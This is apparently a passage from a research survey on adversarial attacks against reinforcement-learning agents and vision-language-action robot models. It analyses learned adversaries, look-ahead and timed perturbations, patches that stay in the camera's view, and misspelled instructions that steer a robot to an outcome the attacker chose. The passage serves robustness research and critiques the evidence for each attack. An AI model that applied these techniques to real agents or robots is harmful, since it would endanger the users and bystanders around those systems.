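An attacker with a temporal budget of many steps has to plan, because each perturbation affects the state in which the next one is applied, and therefore the later terms of the performance difference lemma. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of success, and the attacker can choose between two initial perturbations. The first would lower the chance to 80%, and the best follow-up would lower it to 75%. The second would lower it only to 88% but leave a bowl at the edge of the table, where the next perturbation would lower it to 30%. An attacker who maximizes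 the immediate loss would choose the first and leave the robot with a 75% chance of success instead of 30%.

Reinforcement learning solves this kind of problem, with the attacker as the agent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) build on the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which they introduced in 2020. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary that sees the true state s and shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), for instance all states within a distance ε of s. The agent chooses its action as if ŝ were true, but the next state depends on s and that action.

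If the agent's policy π is fixed and has no memory, the agent and its surroundings together form a new decision process for the attacker. The attacker's "action" is the choice of ŝ, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and the probability of moving from s to s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

The false state determines how likely the agent is to take each action, and the true state determines what each action leads to. An optimal policy for this process is an optimal attack, and one exists under mild conditions. The attacker can search for it with ordinary reinforcement learning by running the agent many times, without access to the inside of its network. Such an attacker also works in closed loop. It sees how the agent responded to the last perturbation and can adjust the next one, so it can plan for the agent's recovery.

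Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. Its policy is an exact lookup table, so there is no neural network to attack. The adversary may shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. A single shift can cause at most one wrong move, but the optimal adversary kept shifting the position, so the agent repeatedly ran into a trap and never reached the target. A policy with memory, computed for the same adversary, almost eliminated the effect, which indicates that the original policy was vulnerable because it treated each observation as accurate.

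For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the adversary. They tested it on four simulated bodies that earn reward for moving forward and observe numerical readings of their own state instead of camera images. The table below shows average returns over 50 episodes. Every attack in it perturbed the observations throughout the episode, and all attacks on a given body had the same per-step limit.

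| Body | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action at each step | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Constant interference alone doesn't explain the damage, since random noise on every step reduced Ant's return by only 7%. Changing the agent's action as much as possible at each step did far more harm. The strongest earlier attack, which used a learned estimate of each action's long-term value, was more harmful still and mostly made the bodies stop moving. The learned adversary made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards, which requires many wrong actions that all push in the same direction.

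The size of its advantage is less certain. For Hopper and Walker2d, the last two columns differ by less than the variation between episodes. Zhang and colleagues also tried many settings for those two attacks and reported the most harmful, which makes the two attacks look stronger relative to the others.

### Myopic and look-ahead attacks on the same budget

Comparing attacks that distribute the same total perturbation differently across steps is a more direct test of planning. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) attacked the agent's actions instead of its observations. Their *myopic* attack chooses each perturbation separately, within a fixed limit b per step. Their *look-ahead* attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps and may divide it unevenly. Lee and colleagues set b = B/H to keep the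 totals comparable.

The look-ahead attack needs a copy of the agent and its environment. At each step, it simulates the rest of the window in the copy, computes a perturbation for every simulated step, divides the remaining budget among them and applies only the first. It then subtracts the amount used and replans from the agent's actual state, so errors in the forecast don't accumulate.

The main test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently, with ten episodes per setting. With a budget of 3 for every five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's score. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack began to have a visible effect, while the look-ahead attack reduced the score severely. The attacks were generally weaker when the same budget had to last ten steps instead of five. In one episode, the lander touched down, rose again and hovered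 until time ran out, burning fuel. Look-ahead attacks also tended to do more harm than myopic ones with a second learning algorithm and on several simulated walking bodies. This advantage shrank at high budgets, where the myopic attack already did about as much damage as it could.

The look-ahead attack could put more than b into a single step, which the myopic attack could not, so some of its advantage may come from stronger individual perturbations rather than from planning. With ten episodes per setting and results shown mainly as box plots, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

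Lee and colleagues also compared concentrating the look-ahead attack's budget in a few strong perturbations with spreading it over many weaker ones. Spreading it out usually did more harm. In Lunar Lander, the concentrated attacks tended to switch off the thrusters that slow the fall, but the agent could often fire them between attacks in time to avoid a crash. Under continuous attack, it had no such pause and kept drifting further from a path it could recover from. Beyond a certain strength, adding budget to a single perturbation also has little extra effect.

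This is the closest match in these experiments to the one-variable example, where five pushes in a row had an effect that five separate ones could not. The match isn't exact, because the continuous attack used weaker perturbations and more of them. In the Lunar Lander episode that Lee and colleagues plotted, the concentrated attack also stopped around step 30 while the other continued, so the two probably didn't use the same total amount of perturbation.

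### Steering an agent towards another goal

A long sequence of perturbations can do more than make an agent fail. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) took eight agents trained to win at Pong and tried to make them play for a different reward. The new reward gave one point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, whether or not the opponent returned it.

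They placed a second neural network between the game and the agent to add a small perturbation to every input. They trained the two networks together as if they were a single agent playing for the new reward, but changed only the added network. That network thus learned which perturbations made the agent's own responses serve the new goal. This training required a copy of the game and access to the inside of the agent's network.

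Each agent played 40,000 frames from each of five starting points. Without an attack, the agents hit the middle fifth about 100 times by chance while trying to win. Under attack, they scored about as well on the new reward as agents that Tretschk and colleagues trained for it from the start. At the strength used here, the perturbations were visible, but not enough to disturb a human player.

One changed frame can't produce this behavior, because the agent has to move the paddle to the right spot over many frames to place the ball, and then do so again for the next ball. The attack can also still work when it occasionally fails to control the agent. For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues built an attack in which a separate planner chose the agent's next action and a standard image attack tried to impose it. For five of the agents, this attack imposed the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time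 and scored about as well on the new reward as the learned perturbations. For the other three, it succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time and scored much lower.

Pong is a simple game, and these agents are small by today's standards, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues have since pursued a similar aim against VLAs.

### The worst case under persistent perturbation

The harm caused by a learned adversary is only a lower bound, because a better adversary might cause more. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) looked for a guarantee that covers every sequence of perturbations within a per-step limit, even one that never ends.

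In the one-variable example, suppose every push is at most 0.5 in size, in either direction. If the error is at most 2.5 now, the next error is at most 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. An error that starts within this range can therefore never leave it, whatever the timing or signs of the pushes. For a neural network, the calculation also needs a bound on the actions that the network can output over a range of inputs, which Wang and colleagues computed with existing tools for checking image classifiers. They then searched for a range of readings and a range of actions such that readings within the first range always lead to actions within the second, and these actions, even with the worst perturbations, keep the readings within the first.

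Wang and colleagues' test case was a small network controlling a cart that balances a pole. The attacker could falsify only the measured angle of the pole. An older method, which describes the network only by how strongly its output can respond to its input, could give no guarantee for perturbations above 0.014°. For a tilt of at most 0.7°, the new method could guarantee safety against perturbations up to 5.3 times that size (about 0.07°).

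They also designed an attack to increase the angle at one chosen later time. They calculated how a perturbation at each step would affect that angle, then gave each perturbation the sign that increases it. In the one-variable example, this rule produces constant pushes against the normal agent and alternating pushes against the one that overcorrects, and both build up to 5.

With perturbations limited to 5 units (0.07°), a million steps of random perturbation tilted the pole by at most 5.2 units, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The designed sequence tilted it by 31.4 units, about 29 standard deviations, in only 2,500 steps (50 seconds) by exciting the resonance of the cart, the pole and the controller together. Random perturbations rarely excite this resonance, so someone who ran only the random test might conclude that larger tilts practically never happen.

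A tilt of 31.4 units is only 0.44°, but the experiment shows a sixfold difference between two attacks with the same per-step limit, which is how far random testing can underestimate a coordinated attack. The designed sequence may not be the worst one, because Wang and colleagues simplified the network's behavior when they computed it. For perturbations of 5 units, the worst possible tilt is between the 31.4 units that the attack reached and the 50 that the guarantee allows.

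## How can one act by an attacker disturb many steps?

An attacker can disturb many steps by sticking a patch on a robot's table once. If the patch stays in view for a 220-step episode and the policy receives a new image at every step, all 220 images are disturbed, so the attack is sustained over the whole episode. Altering a single frame of the camera feed is also one act, but it may disturb only one of the images the policy receives.

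The agent's chance to recover depends on what reaches it, so a perturbation must count as "single" only if it reaches the agent once. The table below counts this way for a made-up episode of 220 steps. Each time the policy receives an input and chooses what to do counts as one *look*.

| What the attacker does once | How the agent works | Disturbed looks | Actions chosen from them |
|---|---|---|---|
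| Alters one frame | Looks at every step | 1 | 1 |
| Alters one frame | Looks at every step, with the last four frames as input | 4 | 4 |
| Alters one frame that the policy uses | Carries out eight actions per look | 1 | 8 |
| Places a patch before the start | Looks at every step | 220 | 220 |
| Alters the instruction before the start | Carries out eight actions per look | 28 | 220 |

These are upper limits on the influence of each act, since a disturbed look may still lead to the right action.

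### Frames that stay in the input

One image from Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Many game-playing agents therefore receive several recent frames at once, a technique called *frame stacking*. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) defines the agent's input at step t as its last N observations. With N = 4, a frame altered at step 100 stays in the input through step 103. An attacker who alters every tenth frame disturbs four decisions in ten, and one who alters every fourth frame disturbs all of them.

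Stacking also weakens the attack, because changing one frame leaves the other three in the stack clean. The attacker has to alter four frames in a row to control the whole input. Tekgul and Marchal point out that some earlier attacks perturbed the entire stack, including frames that the agent had already stored. In their threat model, the attacker can read the agent's memory but not change it. They argue that an attacker who could rewrite the memory would not need adversarial perturbations.

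A frame moves through the agent's stack of recent frames as it ages, so an attacker who can't rewrite it needs a perturbation that works in every position. One such attack adds the same pattern to every frame. The attacker computes the pattern in advance from one recorded episode, with access to the agent's network, and can then add it to anything the agent sees. On three Atari games and three types of agent, precomputed perturbations cut the return by up to 100%, even with a per-pixel limit of 0.01. Applying one takes about 0.027 milliseconds, well within the 17 milliseconds or so between frames in a game running at 60 frames per second.

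### Eight actions from one look

Action chunking also lets one corrupted image affect several steps, because the agent chooses several actions from a single image. In the settings Puthumanaillam and colleagues used for nine VLAs, OpenVLA carries out one action per image, Octo four and OpenVLA-OFT eight. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and carries out the first ten.

A chunk of eight actions takes 0.4 seconds at 20 actions per second. If a false image arrives just as the policy is about to choose a chunk, the robot starts one of the eight resulting actions every 0.05 seconds, from 0 to 0.35 seconds. The policy doesn't use another image until 0.40 seconds, so even if the first action visibly goes wrong, the robot still carries out the other seven.

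In the one-variable example, suppose the true error is 0 but the agent reads −1. An agent that takes a new reading at every step makes one wrong correction of 0.3 and then sees the result. An agent that plans eight steps from the same reading makes corrections of 0.3, 0.24, 0.19 and so on, which would have brought a real error of −1 close to zero. Instead they push the error from 0 to 1.98, because they add up and the error grows by 10% per step with no new reading to correct it. For the agent that plans eight steps, a false reading of about −1.5 is enough to bring the error to the failure limit of 3, compared with one of size 10 for the agent that takes a new reading at every step.

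In the performance difference lemma, this attack is still a single term, but the "action" in that term is the whole chunk.

Chunks also make most frames useless to the attacker. If the policy reads one frame for every eight actions, it never receives the other seven, so an attacker who alters one frame at random has a one-in-eight chance of affecting anything. On average this affects one action, the same as for an agent that reads a frame at every step, but the affected actions come in blocks of eight. An attacker who knows when the policy reads a frame can affect the whole block every time.

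The two features can also combine. If a policy keeps the images from its last four looks and carries out eight actions after each, one false image can influence 32 actions, or 1.6 seconds of movement. (Some agents keep memories for much longer, and a bowl that the arm has knocked aside stays there after the image is gone.)

### The same perturbation on every frame

A mark on the camera lens affects every image the agent receives. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of constant disturbance in *Consistent Attack* and gave a patch stuck on the sensor as a physical example. Their agents had up to 500 actions to reach a given point in a simulated building.

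Under a constant perturbation δ, the agent behaves in state s as it would normally behave in s + δ. The standard method, borrowed from image classification, is to collect images from normal runs and search for a δ that changes the agent's preferred action on as many of them as possible. This ignores that an attacked agent soon reaches states that normal runs don't visit, and that some wrong actions reduce the return much more than others. Ying and colleagues therefore derived a formula for how the return changes with δ. It averages over the states that the agent reaches under attack and weights each action by its long-term value there. One version of their attack requires no feedback except whether the agent reached its goal.

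The table gives task success rates in three collections of buildings, with each perturbation computed from five recorded runs.

| Sensor | Buildings | No attack | Standard method | Goal-based version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color camera | Habitat-test | 52% | 13% | 5% |
| Color camera | Gibson | 83% | 5% | 1% |
| Color camera | Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 2% |
| Depth sensor | Habitat-test | 93% | 48% | 49% |
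| Depth sensor | Gibson | 92% | 44% | 5% |
| Depth sensor | Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 1% |

For the color camera, the standard method did most of the damage, although it didn't account for how one step leads to the next. Planning across steps made a large difference for the depth sensor in the Gibson buildings. In Habitat-test, it made a difference only when Ying and colleagues used more data. With 15 runs, a version that uses the full reward lowered success to 16%, while success under the standard method stayed at 49%. They didn't test a random constant pattern of the same strength, so it isn't clear how much of the damage any lasting disturbance would have caused.

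*AdvNav* applies the idea to newer agents that follow written directions. The perturbation is a smooth pattern of light and dark, similar to haze or dust on the lens, that stays the same for the whole route. But Li and Jiang search for a new pattern for each instruction, in up to 20 rounds of ten candidates, so a single pattern may take 200 trial runs on the same route. The attacker needs only the model's action probabilities and the outcome of each run, not access to its internals.

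The outcome alone is a poor guide for this search, because most small changes to the pattern leave the route unchanged. Li and Jiang therefore also measure how close the agent came to choosing a wrong action at each step, which can guide the search even before any action changes. In one comparison, random search made the agent fail on 23% of the instructions it could normally follow. Searching by the outcome raised this to 31%, by this measure to 46%, and by both to 48%.

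Which lasting disturbance works best depends on the agent. A black square over part of the view made HAMT, a network trained for navigation, fail on 39% of instructions, while a change in brightness made it fail on 8%. For MapGPT, which uses a large language model (here Qwen3-VL) to choose each move, the square caused failure on 18% of instructions and the brightness change on 49%. The MapGPT figures may be somewhat inflated, because Li and Jiang count any instruction that succeeded once without an attack and failed under one. If the model's choices vary between runs, a search over many trials will also pick up chance failures.

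### A patch designed from the first second of a run

An attacker in the same room as a robot may be able to watch only the start of a task before placing a patch. The patch study by Wang and colleagues tests this situation. The attacker sees the first 10 to 40 frames (0.5 to 2 seconds at 20 frames per second), designs one patch from them, and leaves it in place for all later frames. The attacker also needs information from inside the model, including which parts of the image it attends to.

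Wang and colleagues design the patch to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to turn the arm in a direction that bends its path sharply. They optimize it for both aims on the early frames only, hoping that the effect carries over to unseen images.

The table shows their results for OpenVLA, converted to task success rates. The drops are approximate because the success rates without an attack come from a different study, by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, which tested OpenVLA on the same four groups of LIBERO tasks.

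| Task group | No attack | Patch from 10 frames | Patch from 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7% | 66.6% | 26.2% |
| Object | 88.4% | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| Goal | 79.2% | 53.0% | 27.2% |
| Long | 53.7% | 29.0% | 13.4% |

Half a second of video was enough to make most attempts fail in the Object group, but it had much less effect in the Spatial group. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the short, tightly constrained motions of the Spatial tasks, which let the robot correct small deviations before the end. The attack was slightly weaker with 40 frames than with 30 in three of the four groups. They suggest that in the shorter tasks, 40 frames leave too little of the episode to disturb.

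The comparison with an older type of patch is more informative about recovery. Both patches stayed in view for the rest of the episode, and the attacker designed both from the same 30 frames. With the older patch, the robot left its path briefly and typically recovered. With the new one, it made short attempts to recover and then veered off again. The number of disturbed images therefore doesn't alone determine whether the robot recovers. A patch can appear in every image and still push the arm in ways that the policy can correct, much like the alternating pushes that mostly cancelled out in the one-variable example.

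Wang and colleagues also printed a patch 18 centimeters square and stood it in the workspace of a real robot arm, facing an overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls, with 50 trials per condition. They did not test a harmless printed patch for comparison. In the simulations by Han and colleagues described earlier, even a harmless patch made OpenVLA fail more often, so part of the physical effect may come from having an unfamiliar object in view.

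### One instruction, read at every look

A VLA receives its instruction once from the user but rereads it each time it processes new camera images. A changed word is therefore part of the input to every decision, even if the images are perfect.

In *SABER*, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to edit instructions so that robots fail. They trained it against one VLA and tested it on new tasks with that VLA and five others. The average task success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. Most of the drop came from the Goal group, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%; in the Spatial and Object groups it fell by only about nine points. Each model attempted just 15 episodes per group, so one episode changes a single model's success rate in a group by almost seven points.

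A second editor, trained to delay the robot, made action sequences 55% longer on average. Its edits were much larger, at about 122 characters per instruction compared with 13 for the editor trained to cause failure. If failed episodes ran until the step limit, some of the extra length reflects failure rather than delay.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues set the attacker the harder goal of causing a particular wrong outcome, such as the bowl ending up on the plate when the user asked for the stove. The altered instruction must still read as the original command, without mentioning what the attacker wants. They counted only episodes in which the robot could do both tasks when asked plainly, which excludes failures due to lack of skill. Attack success rates ranged from 82.8% to 97.5% across the nine VLAs, and the attacks typically changed two to five characters.

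These rates are far higher than the 20-point drop in *SABER*, but the attackers worked under very different conditions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for a separate wording for each episode, ran promising candidates in that exact scene, and measured success in the same scene. The editor in *SABER* worked on tasks it had not trained on and could use its editing tools at most four times. The higher rates show that a harmful wording usually exists close to the original command. *SABER* gives a better idea of how easily an attacker can find one without first practising on the task.

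### Forcing an action and choosing an outcome

A single altered instruction can also force a particular movement. Puthumanaillam and colleagues name *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) as the closest earlier work. They report that Jones and colleagues adapted a chatbot attack that adds text to the end of a prompt, and that the added text made OpenVLA keep outputting a chosen low-level action over many steps as the camera images changed.

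This is enough to ruin a task, since an arm that keeps moving left won't put the bowl on the stove. It also won't put the bowl on the plate, because each stage of that task needs a different action. The right moment to close the gripper depends on where the arm is, which depends on every earlier action under the altered instruction. A wording that produces the desired actions on recorded images may therefore fail once the robot moves and sees other images.

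Puthumanaillam and colleagues deal with this the way DAgger deals with a learner's mistakes. They run a candidate wording, collect the images the robot actually encounters, and record what the same policy would do in each of them if given the attacker's command openly. They add these examples to the data for scoring the next candidates and repeat.

They also give a bound on how far the robot can end up from where the open command would have taken it:

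final distance ≤ L Σ αᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ εₖ, summed over the looks k = 0 to K − 1.

Here εₖ is the difference between the robot's actions after look k and the actions the open command would have produced in the same state. L limits how strongly the actions affect the next state, and α limits how much a gap between the two runs can grow from one look to the next. With 28 looks and α = 1.1, a mismatch at the first look counts 13 times as much as one at the last. With α = 0.8, a mismatch at the first look hardly counts, because later actions have time to repair it.

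The agent's ability to correct errors now helps the attacker. In the earlier examples, feedback brought the agent back towards its user's goal, but when the policy misreads an altered instruction as "plate", feedback brings the arm back towards the plate. The attacker doesn't need to get every action right, because the policy corrects small errors along the way.

Measurements inside one of the VLAs, π₀.₅, support this reading. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity for the misspelled destination with its activity for the correct spelling, the robot's first actions no longer resembled those for the attacker's goal. Doing the same for words such as "put" and "bowl" had little effect, so the attack depended on how the model represented the misspelled destination. Under attack, the robot's actions stayed closer for most of the episode to those for the attacker's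 goal than to those for the real one.

The attack also worked on a small physical arm with three VLAs, where the objects' starting positions varied by up to about three centimeters. In 15 trials per condition for each task, the arm reliably did the original task under the normal instruction and mostly failed it under the altered one. New camera images helped little, because an image shows where the bowl is but not where the user wanted it.

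## How do randomly timed attacks compare with attacks at chosen moments?

Suppose an attacker perturbs each step of an episode with probability p, whatever the agent is doing. If the task has a critical window of ten steps, the probability that at least one perturbation falls inside it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 9.6% for p = 0.01, 40% for p = 0.05 and 94% for p = 0.25. The probability of perturbing five given consecutive steps is p⁵, or about 0.1% even for p = 0.25. With p = 0.25, a run of five occurs somewhere in only about 15% of 220-step episodes. Randomly timed attacks are therefore much more likely to hit a critical window than to produce a burst.

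The damage depends on whether a single perturbation can make the task fail or whether it takes several in a row. In a hypothetical example, a robot completes each of two 220-step tasks in 90% of clean episodes. In the "window" task, any perturbation within one particular ten-step window causes failure, and perturbations elsewhere do no harm. In the "burst" task, the attempt fails only if the attacker perturbs five steps in a row.

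| Share of steps perturbed at random | Average number of steps | Task success rate, window task | Task success rate, burst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 11 | 54% | 90% |
| 25% | 55 | 5% | 77% |
| 50% | 110 | 0.1% | 2% |

Measuring a real robot's task success rate at several values of p could show which weakness it has. A steady decline from the lowest rates would suggest that a single hit can make the task fail, while a plateau followed by a collapse would point to errors that build up. Real perturbations sometimes fail. If only one in five makes the action worse, an attack with p = 0.25 does as much harm in the window task as one that always succeeds with p = 0.05.

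An attacker who knows when the decisive window occurs needs one perturbation. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to perturb about 26% of all steps, or 57 per episode, to have a 95% chance of hitting the window. If the window is only three steps long, the share rises to 63%. Choosing the moment avoids the most perturbations when decisive moments are short and rare.

Action chunks change this calculation. If a policy carries out eight actions per image, a ten-step window usually depends on two images. An attacker who alters each camera frame with probability 0.25 then affects the window 44% of the time, compared with 94% for a policy that uses a new image at every step. But each altered image that the chunked policy uses can spoil eight actions in a row, so even random timing produces bursts of affected actions. The chance that five given consecutive actions all come from altered images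 is about 16%, compared with 0.1% without chunking.

### Every tenth frame of Pong

An attacker can also perturb at fixed intervals. Perturbing every tenth step hits any ten-step window exactly once, while random timing at the same rate misses the window 35% of the time. But fixed intervals never produce two perturbations in a row, which random timing at this rate does in about 8% of ten-step windows.

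In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song compared several attack schedules on a Pong-playing agent. They used the same image attack as Huang and colleagues, with pixel shifts of 0.001. When they perturbed only every tenth frame, the attack had little effect.

In a second test, the attacker again computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame, but also added it to the following nine frames. This was as harmful as computing a new perturbation for every frame, even though nine out of ten frames carried one computed for an earlier image. The first schedule was therefore weak because it left most frames unperturbed, not because the attacker computed so few perturbations.

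In the third schedule, Kos and Song perturbed a frame only if the agent's own running estimate of the value V exceeded a threshold, which happens when the agent is close to scoring. This schedule used about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which used 125.

The result is good evidence that the number of perturbations alone doesn't determine the harm, although it comes from a single game and Kos and Song plot the effects without giving numbers. It is weaker evidence that the choice of moment made the difference. The value estimate changes gradually as the ball moves, so the frames above the threshold probably came in runs. If so, the value-guided schedule differed from the regular one both in attacking at better moments and in attacking several frames in a row. Moving the same runs to random times would separate the two effects, but Kos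 and Song didn't test this, and neither of their blind schedules was random.

### Reading the agent's preferences

Lin and colleagues looked for decisive moments in the agent's action probabilities. Their measure is the gap between the action the agent likes most and the one it likes least:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For example, with the ball close to the paddle, a Pong agent might move up with probability 0.9, stay with 0.08 and move down with 0.02, which gives a gap of 0.88. With the ball far away, the three probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the gap is only 0.03. The attacker perturbs the image if the gap reaches a chosen threshold, and tries to make the agent take its least preferred action. Some agents estimate the value of each action instead of giving probabilities, so Lin and colleagues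 first convert these values into probabilities.

The tests used agents trained with the DQN or A3C algorithm on five Atari games. On average, the timed attack lowered the return as much as an attack on every step, but perturbed only 25% of the steps.

It is less clear how much of this saving comes from choosing the right steps, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare their timing with attacks on a random 25% of steps. At that rate, random timing would put at least one perturbation into 94% of ten-step windows.

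A strong preference also doesn't guarantee that a wrong action loses much value, V − Q. An agent may be almost certain about an action that matters little because it could correct the opposite choice one step later. It may also be undecided between two actions when it is close to disaster.

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting" attack, which lures the agent to a particular state. The attacker first trains a model to predict future game images. To plan, the attacker generates 2,000 possible action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, and repeats the search with sequences similar to those. The attacker then perturbs the image so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the state the agent reaches.

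The attacker chooses when to start this attack but then interferes at every step. The attack succeeds if the final game image is close enough to the target image. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model predicted the future less accurately. Lin and colleagues produced each target by letting the agent take random actions, so every target was reachable, but they don't report how often an undisturbed agent would have come as close.

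### Simulating the damage in advance

An attacker can find decisive moments more directly by predicting what each possible attack would lead to. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) take this approach in their *critical point attack*, which *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates on TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the agent controls the steering.

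The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every step of the race, the attacker uses this model to look three steps ahead, once with the agent driving normally and once for each of 200 steering angles that the attacker could force on the agent for one step before it drives normally again. The attacker then compares how far the car ends up from the middle of the road with and without each forced angle. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, the attacker attacks immediately, and otherwise waits for the next step.

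The agent drives normally again after the forced action, so the forecast includes two steps of recovery. It is a short-range estimate of V − Q that uses distance from the middle of the road in place of expected return. The forecasts correctly predicted whether an attack would cause a crash 81.5% of the time. With a well-chosen threshold, one forced action usually led to a collision or a loss of control.

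For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a second driving agent that chooses from a fixed list of steering angles, since the method of Lin and colleagues requires one. On this agent, attacks timed by preference gap needed about 80 of 400 steps to do the same damage as an attack on one step at a predicted critical point. The forecasts placed attacks at the corners, where the car is unstable, while the preference gap was largest on a straight. The agent strongly preferred one action there because it was earning a lot of reward, but a mistake was easy to correct.

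In Pong and Breakout, the critical point attack needed to perturb two time steps. The attacker has to define danger separately for each game, here by the distance between ball and paddle and the probability that the ball is heading for the edge the agent defends. Predicting rewards instead would avoid this, but Sun and colleagues found that these predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons.

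Their second method, the *antagonist attack*, doesn't require a definition of danger. Like Zhang and colleagues, they train a neural network as the adversary, but theirs decides at each step whether to interfere and which action to force. It can interfere only a fixed number of times per episode. The table gives the number of perturbed steps each method needed to cause a large drop in reward. A dash means they report no figure.

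| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 1 | – | About 80 |
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| Inverted pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |

The advantage over timing attacks by preference gaps is very large in TORCS but modest in Pong and Breakout. Sun and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' figure of 25% of steps, but when they ran that method themselves, it needed to attack only 9% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout.

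The Pong figures also count only the steps needed to make the agent miss one ball. A game lasts until one side has 21 points, so an attacker who forces every point would need at least 42 perturbations, two per point. This is still well below the 120 that Kos and Song used in a whole episode, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 2 and 120.

### Learning when to strike

In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) also train a network to decide when to attack. Their attacker chooses only between perturbing the image and leaving it alone, and earns reward for lowering the agent's score and for attacking rarely.

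A comparison by Li and colleagues shows how little the number of perturbations can matter. The agent scored about 18 in Pong without an attack. Under three attacks, it scored −9.4 with 56% of steps perturbed, −8.7 with 15% and −11.4 with only 4%. Nearly all the perturbations in each attack changed the agent's action, so a higher success rate per step doesn't explain why the attacks with fewer perturbations worked as well. They don't state which timing method produced which result, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods.

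Their main results do compare methods, including one described only as attacks "deployed in a uniform distribution". They credit it to Huang and colleagues, who perturbed every step, but its scores are too high for that. The combined score is the average of two parts: the damage, and the share of successful attacks minus the share of attacked steps. An attack on every step can't score above 0.5, and this one scored between 0.64 and 0.81 with the image attack shown below. It must therefore have perturbed only some steps, probably at random, which would make it one of the few tests of random timing.

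| Game | Uniform | Preference gap | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Seaquest | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Boxing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby, timing attacks by preference gap scored slightly lower than the uniform method. The same happened in both games with two other ways of computing the perturbation. A strong preference therefore seems to be a poor guide to decisive moments in some games. The learned timing scored highest everywhere in this comparison, but it was trained on the same score used to rank the methods. That score combines damage with the number of attacks, so it doesn't show how much damage each method does with the same number of attacks.

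What the attacker learns about timing in one game mostly does not carry over to others. A network trained on Pong scored 0.98 in Pong, while networks trained on Seaquest or Fishing Derby scored 0.04 in it. Someone who wants to attack a robot at its weakest moments would probably have to study that robot doing the same task.

### When a single perturbation is enough

One perturbation is enough when the agent has little room for error or the failure is irreversible. A car taking a corner fast is already close to the edge of the road, and it can't recover from a collision. The attacker therefore has to cause only one failure, within the few steps that the agent would need to recover.

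The walking bodies fit this pattern. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode with the one-legged Hopper ends as soon as it tips too far. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has no such rule and can continue after a stumble. Sun and colleagues needed one perturbation for Hopper and five for HalfCheetah. The ending rule is a likely reason for the difference, but the bodies also differ in balance and speed, which could explain it too. Sun and colleagues also don't define how large a drop in reward counts as a successful attack.

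In Pong, Sun and colleagues found that the agent could recover from one forced action by moving the paddle back in time, but not from two. This may explain why perturbing every tenth frame had so little effect in Kos and Song's experiments. That schedule perturbs one frame in every critical window of ten frames, but never two in a row. The explanation is tentative because the two teams attacked different agents, and a perturbation in Kos and Song's experiments didn't always change the action.

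*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) describes a "time-bomb" attack, which perturbs the input at one time step to change the agent's action at a chosen later step. The attacker uses a model that predicts a sequence of the agent's future actions. Some of these attacks worked, though success varied with the game and the agent's training algorithm. However, adversarial perturbations lowered the total reward no more than random noise did, and the effect depended on when in the episode the attack started. An attacker can thus control a particular action and still do little harm if the agent recovers from it.

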